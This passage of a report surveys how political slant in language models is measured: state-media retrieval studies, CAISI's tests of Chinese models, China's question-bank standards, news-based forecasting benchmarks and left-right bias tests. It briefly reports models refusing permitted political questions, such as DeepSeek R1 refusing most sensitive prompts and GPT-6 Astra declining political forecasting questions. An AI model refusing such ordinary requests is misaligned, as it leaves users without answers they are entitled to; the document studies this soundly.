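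In the follow-up, the researchers gave each model the ten Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the question, drawn either from the language of the question alone or from English and all the claimants' languages. The mixed passages worked better. For Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, consistency rose from 64.2 without retrieval to 74.3 with passages in one language and 78.7 with mixed ones. The gap between claimants fell from 28.7% to 12.2% and 5.9%, respectively. But passages in one language lowered GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 78.6 to 71.7.

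However, Li and colleagues found that models sometimes interpreted the same passages differently to fit the answer they already tended to give, so supplying the same passages does not ensure the same answer.

Wikipedia's editors at least share a rule about neutrality, whereas state media outlets often exist to present their own government's view. For the WorldStateMedia study, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with state media articles in place of Wikipedia. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and varied two things:

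- **Audience.** The articles were either in English, which the researchers treat as aimed at foreigners, or in the country's own languages, aimed at its citizens. For English-speaking countries, the domestic set included English articles.
- **Choice of outlets.** A question in Russian could draw on Russian state outlets alone, or on the pooled outlets of all claimants.

Four models, two audiences and two choices of outlets make 16 settings. The table compares them with the eight settings that used Wikipedia.

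| Source of the documents | Agreement with Wikipedia rose | Little or no change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Giving a model Wikipedia articles predictably moves its answers toward Wikipedia's. The state media result is more informative because it shows that retrieval does not automatically move answers toward the answer key. Li and colleagues call the change a loss of factuality, but the same ambiguity applies here. An article about a country's legal rights might lead a model to name the claimant with the better legal case instead of the one in control. That would lower its score without making it less accurate about who governs the territory.

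The gap between claimants is better evidence of slant here because it compares answers to the same question in different languages. It was largest when the models were given only one country's English-language outlets, exceeding 100% for Llama and Command-R. A gap above 100% means that a model answers in the controller's favor more than twice as often in the controller's language as in the other claimants' languages, for example 80% of the time against less than 40%.

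Li and colleagues give two possible reasons why English articles had more effect than domestic ones. The English articles, which are aimed at foreigners, may be more partisan, or models may be more easily swayed by English text. The study did not separate these explanations, which could be done by translating each set of articles into the other language. A third possibility is that English-language outlets write more about the disputes themselves, so a search finds more articles directly about them.

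Pooling the outlets of all claimants made answers more consistent and narrowed the gap for every model and both audiences. Yet answers from the pooled settings agreed least with Wikipedia, especially with domestic articles. One likely reason for the consistency is that a pool gives the model similar documents whatever language the user writes in. But a model that answers consistently could still be repeating one government's claim to everyone, as the example of Varn shows.

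A pool of articles may also be unbalanced. In the researchers' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian coverage, the Russian outlets had about 50 times as many English articles as the Ukrainian ones. A search of both sets therefore has far more chances to find a close match from the Russian side. Taking the same number of articles from each claimant would show whether volume affects the answer.

These settings are harsher than an ordinary web search, which would also return private newspapers, encyclopedias and foreign reports. Li and colleagues intend the single-country version to represent languages in which one state's media dominate the available sources. The four models are also old, dating from 2024, and the researchers chose them to allow comparison with their earlier work. They leave it to later studies to test newer models, which may be better at recognising a partisan source or at distinguishing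 control from legal title.

### CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation mostly covered ability, cost and security, but also included a test of political narratives.

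NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models. According to the announcement, CAISI built the evaluation's private benchmarks with unnamed academic institutions and other federal agencies. A US government agency therefore helped decide which of the Chinese government's claims count as misleading.

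CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains the scoring. Each question comes with a set of Party talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of those points that the model's answer aligns with, averaged across questions. Suppose two questions have four talking points each. If the model's first answer aligns with one point and its second with none, the answers score 25% and 0%, and the model's score is 12.5%.

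TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as the American models to do so in English, and four to six times as likely in Chinese. The figure of four times makes these answers sound more common than they were, since most of V3.1's answers did not repeat the talking points even in Chinese.

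CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, its answers aligned with about 26% of the talking points, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but they aligned with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues found in commercial chatbots. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look heavily slanted or nearly neutral by choosing the language. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so the Kimi scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek ones.

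CAISI describes a model with a high score as "highly censored", but a score based only on repeating a government's claims would miss refusals to discuss them. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that DeepSeek R1 refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. Repetition and refusal both leave the user worse off, but they are different faults for a developer to fix.

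CAISI's reports on more recent Chinese models have concentrated on other subjects. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers ability, security and safeguards against misuse. Neither reports a narrative score. The July report on Moonshot's newer model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concerns hacking. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the agency's new name, still lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the agency's tasks.

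*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test of newer models by Vals AI, a private company that evaluates models for businesses. Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in several languages, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to 1 (most). Some Chinese models gave answers that freely criticised the Chinese government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

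Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority on a question of values, or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This is broader than CAISI's standard, since an official position can be correct. For example, the People's Republic holds China's seat at the United Nations, and its government says so. Read literally, the definition would move a model toward the pro-China end of the scale for stating this fact. With this definition, readers at least know whose perspective the score reflects and can discount the score if they don't share it.

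Developers also build other products on the models in these tests. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes tests of models built on Chinese ones and concludes that developers had difficulty removing the Party's "information guidance", its policy of shaping public opinion. A European could therefore encounter a slant in a chatbot without knowing that the chatbot was built on a Chinese model.

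### China's question banks

The Chinese government also tests models for political content, but it wants different answers. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a 2023 directive requires Chinese developers to teach their models to follow "core socialist values", which the newspaper interprets as support for the ruling party's narratives.

The test itself is in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must build three banks of questions:

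- at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, to which at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%.

The 31 risks include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy, which developers elsewhere also test for. The first group, however, is content that violates core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

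The government defines the risks and the pass marks, and leaves companies to write some of the questions and answers. This gives them some freedom, but a company that fears losing permission to operate has reason to treat doubtful questions as forbidden.

CAISI's test and the Chinese one could reward opposite answers to the same question. If a user asks whether the Party's account of a protest is true, an answer that contradicts it might score well on CAISI's test but count as damaging the country's image under the Chinese test. CAISI publishes a comparison that buyers can ignore, whereas Chinese companies must satisfy their regulators before offering a chatbot to the public.

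### When a government writes the answer key

A test's answers can be correct even if a government was involved in the test. If a foreign ministry denies that a prison exists, but satellite images, official records and former prisoners all establish that it does, a model that repeats the denial is wrong, whoever wrote the question. Rejecting the question because an American agency wrote it would be the same kind of prejudgement as rejecting a statement because its author is Chinese.

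The test's authorship is still a good reason to examine it closely. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI ran the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that directed it to study Chinese models. An agency with this task can write every question carefully and still have no reason to include questions about its own government's claims.

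A one-sided choice of topics can slant a test even if every answer in its key is true. Suppose model A repeats 12% of Norland's false claims and 3% of Estmark's, while model B repeats 3% of Norland's and 12% of Estmark's. Estmark's government writes 100 questions about Norland's false claims and reports that A is four times as likely as B to spread propaganda. Norland's government writes 100 questions about Estmark's false claims and reports the reverse. On a test with 50 questions of each kind, both models would repeat 7.5% of the false claims.

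CAISI found evidence that DeepSeek's models repeated more Chinese official narratives than the American models did. Because the test covers only Chinese Communist Party narratives, it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 or Opus 4 would repeat misleading claims from Washington. CAISI's comparison may be enough for someone choosing between the models for a Chinese politics course, but finding the model least influenced by any government also requires a test that covers other governments' claims.

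Topics can also be one-sided within a single country. If every question concerns something a government has lied about, a model that always contradicts that government will get a perfect score. Such a test can't distinguish knowledge from hostility to the government, and a model that passes it might still contradict the same government's accurate figures on rainfall or road deaths.

Whoever writes the answer key has more discretion in calling a statement "misleading" than in calling it "false". A true statement about economic growth can mislead if it is given in place of an answer about arrests, but reasonable people will disagree about how much context an answer needs. A model may also report a government's position without endorsing it. Tonneau and colleagues found that both models and trained readers had trouble telling reporting from endorsement in pages about pro-Kremlin narratives,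 and CAISI's graders face a similar task.

Outsiders can't easily settle these doubts about CAISI's test because the benchmark is private. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without changing its other answers. CAISI could release a random tenth of the questions with their talking points and let researchers from several countries inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

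### What a mirrored test would need

A mirrored test would apply the same procedure to the Chinese and American governments. The simplest version would ask about Chinese prisons and American prisons in the same words, changing only the country's name. This works for general questions, such as whether a country's courts are independent, but works badly for particular events, because the swapped question may describe something that never happened.

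A better method would start with 200 statements chosen at random from each foreign ministry's briefings and matched by subject. Researchers would have people check them all against the same standard of evidence. Including the true statements in the test would expose a model that automatically contradicts a government. If 120 of Norland's statements are true and 80 are false, a model that rejects all 200 is right about all of the false ones and none of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as that of a model that accepts everything.

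The researchers should check both governments' statements by the same procedure, but they need not use the same number of false statements from each. If the checkers find 80 false statements from Norland and 20 from Estmark, discarding 60 of Norland's would hide a real difference between the governments. The researchers should report the rate at which a model repeats each side's false statements. A model that repeats eight of Norland's 80 and two of Estmark's 20 has repeated four times as many from Norland, but only because Norland produced four times as many. The rate is 10% for both, so the model was no more likely to repeat a false statement from one government than from the other.

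Choosing the checkers would be harder than choosing the statements. If only Americans or only Chinese officials judged the statements, the mirrored test would have the same weakness as existing tests. Requiring people from both countries to agree would give each side a veto, and the most disputed statements would drop out. Checkers from other countries could decide those cases if the researchers published the evidence and the number of split decisions.

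The factual answer key would have to exclude questions of values, such as whether a one-party state is a good form of government, because checking facts cannot settle which government's answer is right. Testers could still ask the model to describe both positions and have supporters of each judge whether the description is fair.

Finally, the researchers would need to ask every question in both countries' languages and at least one other, and report the results for each language separately, because a model such as Kimi K2 Thinking can repeat far more of a government's claims in one language than in another.

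## Forecasting tests built from news archives

A forecasting benchmark asks about events that took place after the model's training data ended, such as an election or a central bank's decision. The model can't have memorised the answers, and the outcome settles each question, so no examiner has to choose between rival views. But many of these benchmarks rely on news at several steps, so slanted coverage can affect the questions, the answers and the evidence a model reads.

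### From article to scored forecast

Researchers collect recent articles and have a language model turn them into questions, which a second model often checks. One question was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer comes from the source article, a later report or an official record. The tested model then makes its forecast, often after searching an archive of pages from before the forecast date.

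The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

### Which events become questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built an early pipeline for *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using articles from NewsAPI, a service that collects news from many publishers. They listed outlets they considered reliable, such as the Associated Press, and obtained 221 questions from 1,019 articles published in July and August 2024. They instructed the model to avoid politics, religion and gender, although one of their sample questions is whether Hawaii will restrict the carrying of weapons.

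A list of trusted outlets can keep out false reports, but it doesn't make the choice of events neutral. Newspapers mostly cover events that happen, such as a referendum that is going ahead, so most questions written from articles have the answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues acknowledged this bias and had GPT-4o write variants of the questions with different places or companies. For example, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to similar ones about Pakistan, Turkey and Iran. This step produced 4,763 questions.

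*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which Paleka co-wrote, calls this fix incomplete. Questions written from articles are often so specific that a reasonable forecaster would expect "no", so a forecaster who knows that they came from articles has an advantage. The variants also keep the original topics, so subjects that the trusted outlets ignore are still missing.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) based its training questions on 248,321 English articles from CC-News, Common Crawl's archive of news pages. Of these articles, 44.3% came from *Forbes*, 32.2% from the *Hindustan Times*, and the rest from the *Irish Times*, Deutsche Welle and CNN. Reuters and the Associated Press were missing because they block Common Crawl's crawler.

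For the test, Chandak and colleagues used five other outlets: Al Jazeera English, *Time*, *The Independent*, Fox News and India's NDTV. They started with 200 questions from each and kept 302 in total. This gives the test a wider range of political views, but not every source is independent, since State Media Monitor classes Al Jazeera as a controlled outlet.

Their filters also favoured events with a wide audience. When an article yielded several valid questions, a model chose the one relevant to the most people, and human reviewers later rejected questions they considered "overly local". These rules keep out trivia but could also remove events that matter greatly in a small country.

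Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news gives their questions a "distributional bias". They add that outlets report some events late, which makes those questions easier, but say this should not affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable if late reports help every model equally. But if one model knows more about the countries the outlets cover, the choice of events can still change a ranking, as the mix of questions does in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues also say that prediction markets, the main alternative source of questions, overrepresent American political news.

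*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) introduced FABENCH, which has 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Its pipeline searches calendars, news and prediction markets from before that date for pending events. This avoids starting from articles that report an outcome, although the researchers disclose that the outcomes were visible when some questions in the first release were written.

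FABENCH's questions also tend to be about events that many people follow. Almost half are about finance and the economy, and the sources for these include the earnings of 45 large American companies and 28 series of American economic statistics.

### How reports settle the answers

Chandak and colleagues require each answer to appear word for word in the source article. This works well for the name of a prime minister but less well for a disputed event such as Estmark's border crossing. A question based on Norland's press might be when the "incursion" will end, while one based on Estmark's might be when the "patrol" will return. The answer to both is the same date, so the difference in wording need not affect the score. But if the question is who will fire first, the two countries' newspapers may give different answers.

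Missing reports can also make the recorded answer wrong. In Paleka and colleagues' harvest questions, "yes" requires confirmation from official statistics or at least three reputable news sources, such as Reuters and Bloomberg. If there isn't enough information, the answer is "no". A model that correctly predicted a good harvest is therefore marked wrong if nobody documented the harvest.

Paleka and colleagues also used an online model to check the answers. They discarded 2,095 of 4,762 questions, or 44%, because the model could not settle them or its answer differed from the source article. They do not report which countries the discarded questions concerned, but questions about countries with little online coverage were probably harder to settle.

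FABENCH takes the answer to each of its agent-written questions from a named official source. This reduces the dependence on news, but it can make a government's statistics the answer key. If the government publishes a false inflation rate, a model that predicts the true one will lose points.

### What the archive contains

FABENCH's archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages from CC-News and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of events and reliance on English-language news "may introduce coverage biases". They add that the archive lacks many pages from companies, regulators and public agencies.

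They tested eight models without search, with the archive, with a web search screened for later information, and with both. They report results on an index,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

on which a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The archive improved every model's overall score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rose from 54.3 to 57.6. But it answered only 265 of the 287 questions in that setting, mostly because it declined political ones, and the researchers scored only the questions it answered.

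The archive lowered the models' scores on geopolitics questions by an average of 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. There were only 15 of these questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An archive also can't correct an error that nearly all its sources share. All eight models gave Disney's live-action *Moana* at least a 72% chance of earning more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, and most of the industry forecasts they found agreed. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast.

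*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) likewise found that adding recent news sometimes improved forecasts and sometimes made them worse, for instance when models relied too heavily on rumours. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that small open models' forecasts depended on the content of the articles they retrieved, regardless of which publisher was named. In other tests, however, larger models have clearly favoured some outlets over others.

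### Conflict forecasts in 22 countries

If models learn about countries partly from news, they might make worse forecasts about countries that get little coverage. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, examined this for 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. She measured coverage as the number of English-language articles in GDELT, a news database, per event in ACLED, which records political violence and protests. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9.

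Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o received only a country's name and a 30-day period, and had to predict whether the conflict there would escalate during that period. Escalation meant that deaths exceeded 130% of the recent baseline. The table shows the models' F1 scores on 660 test cases and their accuracy, which was calculated from Nemkova's results.

| Articles per event | Escalations | Always "yes", F1 | Llama, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 | Llama, accuracy | GPT-4o, accuracy |
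|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 53 of 210 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 25% | 36% |
| 2 to 10 | 74 of 330 | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.356 | 47% | 61% |
| Over 10 | 5 of 120 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 70% | 96% |

Accuracy rises with coverage, but F1 is lowest for the countries with the most coverage. Both patterns largely reflect how often conflicts escalated. A forecaster who always predicts escalation has an F1 score of

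F1 = 2s / (1 + s),

where s is the share of cases that are escalations. As s falls from 25% to 4%, this score falls from 0.403 to 0.080 with no change in skill. A forecaster who always answers "no" would be right in 75%, 78% and 96% of cases in the three groups, so neither model beat that simple rule in any group.

The difference between each model's F1 score and the score from always answering "yes" shows no clear trend with coverage. Llama's score was equal to that baseline in the first group and 0.02 higher in the other two. GPT-4o's was 0.08 lower in the first and third groups and 0.01 lower in the second.

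Nemkova's main conclusion is that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting what will happen in them. The answers support this, since Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries and GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most-covered ones. It is less clear that a lack of coverage caused this behaviour, because Llama also predicted escalation in every test case for Ukraine, Palestine and Israel.

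The attention measure may also be a poor guide to what the models read in training. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but falls in the middle group because it also had the most conflict events. Belarus and Poland are in the most-covered group, although they had almost no conflict and no escalations in the test.

To check whether the neglected conflicts are simply harder to predict, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on recent deaths and similar figures, leaving out the country. Its F1 scores were 0.400, 0.408 and 0.370 in the three groups. She argues that if sparse records explained the language models' failures, the regression would have failed too.

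But similar F1 scores don't mean the conflicts were equally predictable, because escalations were much more common in the least-covered countries. When the regression predicted escalation in those countries, it was right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% of cases that were escalations. In the most-covered countries, it was right 23% of the time, although only 4% of cases were escalations. Recent deaths therefore seem to have predicted escalation much better in the most-covered group, though that group had only five escalations.

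The regression also had information that the language models lacked. Without recent figures, a model has little basis for telling a calm month in Somalia from a violent one. When Nemkova added three months of event counts, overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. But those counts left out deaths, which define an escalation.

News coverage can affect the answer key here too. ACLED relies partly on news reports, and Nemkova notes that the dataset undercounts events where the media have less access. If reporters return to a region after months away, recorded deaths may rise even if the violence has not increased.

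Nemkova acknowledges that she can't establish causation, since neither model's training data is public. A stronger test would give models the same data on deaths for every country and compare countries with similar escalation rates but different amounts of coverage. Continuing a model's pretraining on more news about a neglected country would test the causal claim directly.

### Ownership and party ties in local news

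Adding local-language news would give models more information about neglected countries, but it would also add the slant of local publishers. Nabil (2026), in *BENI Global 10*, collected 522,397 economic articles in ten languages, including Bangla, Swahili and Urdu. He writes that the newspapers reflect their publishers' ownership and political alignment. He also reports that in an earlier version of the corpus, pro-government and opposition newspapers in Bangladesh covered the economy in systematically different ways, and that the new version has the same bias. An archive with only pro-government papers might, for example, contain many reports about new factories and few about rising rice prices.

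Local papers also cover subjects that matter less elsewhere. In Nabil's data, money sent home by workers abroad appears in 11.4% of the Bangla articles and 2.1% of the Portuguese ones. A monthly index based on the Bangla articles reduced the error in forecasts of Bangladesh's inflation from 3.62 to 3.11 percentage points, so local news can be useful despite its slant.

These figures need checking because the paper labels its charts as placeholders and describes its Hindi and Urdu source both as a news aggregator and as derived from Wikipedia. Articles in eight of the ten languages also lack publication dates, so anyone using them in a benchmark would first have to work out which ones appeared before the forecast date.

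### Replacing the news sources

No published study appears to test how forecasting scores change when a benchmark's news sources are replaced with those of another country or political side. FABENCH's comparison of its archive with web search comes closest. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, scores averaged 0.92 points higher with web search than with the archive. But web search added pages from companies and regulators as well as more news, and FABENCH did not vary the country or politics of its sources, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of slant.

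A direct experiment would use the same number of scheduled events from each of, say, 20 countries, and determine the outcomes from records checked by people from several countries. For each country, researchers would build three archives of equal size, one each from the international English-language press, pro-government local outlets and opposition local outlets. The same model would forecast every event several times with each archive. Translating all the articles into one language would separate the effect of the source from that of the language.

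The Brier score alone could miss a slant. Suppose a government meets 100 of 200 targets. With the pro-government archive, a model gives every target a probability of 0.6, and with the opposition archive 0.4. The Brier score is the same in both cases:

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

The average of p − y is +0.1 with the pro-government archive, because the model is too optimistic about the government, and −0.1 with the opposition archive.

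Researchers should also write separate sets of questions from each group of outlets and test every set with every archive. Changing either the questions or the archive while keeping the other fixed shows whether a model's rank depends on the choice of questions or on the evidence it read.

Such a test would need more questions than FABENCH has. For GPT-6 Astra, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between web search and the archive ran from −0.14 to 2.31 points. Four times as many questions would make the interval about half as wide.

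## Scoring chatbots for left-right slant

Researchers who score chatbots for left-right slant must decide for themselves what a neutral answer looks like, because no event will settle a question such as whether a country should keep the death penalty. They have chosen different standards, and the same model can look strongly left-leaning in one test and close to the centre in another.

### Political questionnaires

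Early studies mostly used questionnaires designed for people, especially the political compass test, which Feng and colleagues gave to RoBERTa and GPT-2. The test has 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had used the test on language models. In ten of them, the researchers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

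Without such a prompt, models often did not pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, and four never gave a usable answer. A Mistral model gave the most, answering 75.8% of the statements usably. Of 100 unusable answers the researchers read, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only six were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore removes the balanced answers that a test of neutrality should reward.

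Small changes in prompt wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That difference is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under the other.

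The researchers then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a Mistral model on 23. Neither switched in the other direction on any statement. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes moved the models to the right. Some of this shift may have little to do with politics. If a model tends to agree in multiple-choice tests and disagree in essays, its score depends on how many of the statements express left-wing views.

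Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends this choice by citing earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The rewording experiment is compatible with that evidence, since both models stayed economically left and libertarian under all ten wordings. The direction of a score is therefore more reliable than its size, and a gap of a point or two between models means little.

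A questionnaire also needs a zero point. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application. They converted each model's agreement with the five main parties in parliament into imaginary seats and calculated

θ = Σ p<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub> / Σ n<sub>i</sub>,

where n<sub>i</sub> is a party's number of seats and p<sub>i</sub> its place in the chamber, from −1 for Die Linke on the left to 1 for the AfD on the right, in steps of 0.5. If a model's agreement translated into 24, 22, 22, 18 and 14 seats from left to right, its score would be (−24 − 11 + 0 + 9 + 14) / 100 = −0.12, a lean of 12% to the left. The real models leaned left by 13.5% on average in German and 15.0% in English. The smallest averaged 9% and the largest 22%.

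The zero point on this scale is the position of the Greens, because they are the middle party of the five. Exler and colleagues describe the Greens as centre-left, yet a model that agreed only with the Greens would score as exactly central. The distribution of seats after the 2025 election leans right on the same scale, so the models would appear even further left if compared with how Germans voted.

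*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures so that its results would depend less on any one. The first was the average score across three questionnaires. The other three used text the models wrote freely, and measured whether its vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which political side its policy recommendations favoured, and how positively it described 290 public figures. Chat models leaned left on all four. Models that had received only pretraining scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly left on the other measures. Rozado suspects that these models often answered the questionnaires incoherently, which would pull their scores toward the middle.

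### IssueBench and realistic writing tasks

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, but they often ask it to write something. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *IssueBench* from 1.77 million prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gives about 2.49 million prompts.

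The researchers tested eight models from 2024 with 1,000 of the templates. Llama 3.1 rated each text on a five-point scale from only favourable to only critical, or marked it as a refusal. Its F1 score was 0.77 on 500 texts that people had labelled, and 0.88 when the researchers ignored the difference between "only" and "mostly".

Even when the prompt named an issue neutrally, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of these its usual stance was favourable or critical. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as its criticism of domestic violence. It was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion but wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

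To find out whether such stances favour a party, Röttger and colleagues compared them with votes on iSideWith, a website where visitors answer political questions. Only 20 issues matched. For each group of voters and each model, they subtracted the share opposed from the share in favour, which gives a score from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

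The models also seemed more extreme than either party's voters on ten issues. On the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04 and the models about −0.5. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a text that is mostly critical but mentions some advantages counts as fully opposed. A model that leans mildly against a policy in every text would get the same score as a group of voters who all reject it.

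The wording of an issue can also affect the result. "The reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal, so a model asked to write about it might explain why the goal matters. The same model could write more critically about "the cost of climate policy."

### Ratings by 10,000 Americans

Another way to judge a chatbot's answers is to ask the public. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations in head-to-head comparisons, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

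On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' perception is the strongest part of this evidence, because they should have seen much less slant if people simply called any answer to the left of their own views slanted.

Respondents perceived a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, they rated the models from Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral, and those from Elon Musk's company xAI as having the second-strongest left slant. In Rozado's ranking of 20 chat models, by contrast, two of Google's Gemini models were the most slanted and xAI's Grok was the second least slanted. The two studies used different model versions and measured different things. Rozado's measures included partisan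 vocabulary and praise for politicians, which may hardly affect how a reader judges an answer about school vouchers.

Readers seem to judge slant partly by what a text leaves out. An Alibaba model generated an answer claiming that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and respondents considered it left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Developers can therefore reduce perceived slant without retraining a model.

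### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six newer models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
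| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya comes from the right-wing platform Gab, which markets it as built on conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model and took only right-leaning positions on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's public statements.

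All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the newspaper may have used 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, and only the larger gaps are informative. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test contradict scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could be scored as less balanced for answering accurately.

### 148,302 texts about Swedish politics

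*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026) adapts IssueBench to Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers took 97 issues from three voting advice applications and added ten of their own, nearly all of them policy proposals. They combined these with 77 writing tasks and three framings, all in Swedish, and collected 148,302 responses from six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the responses, and the researchers converted the labels to scores from −2 (only opposes the proposal) to 2 (only supports it).

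A model's position on a proposal is the average of these numbers. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that only supported the idea, one that mostly did, 25 neutral ones, 17 that mostly opposed it and 20 that only opposed it. Its position was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

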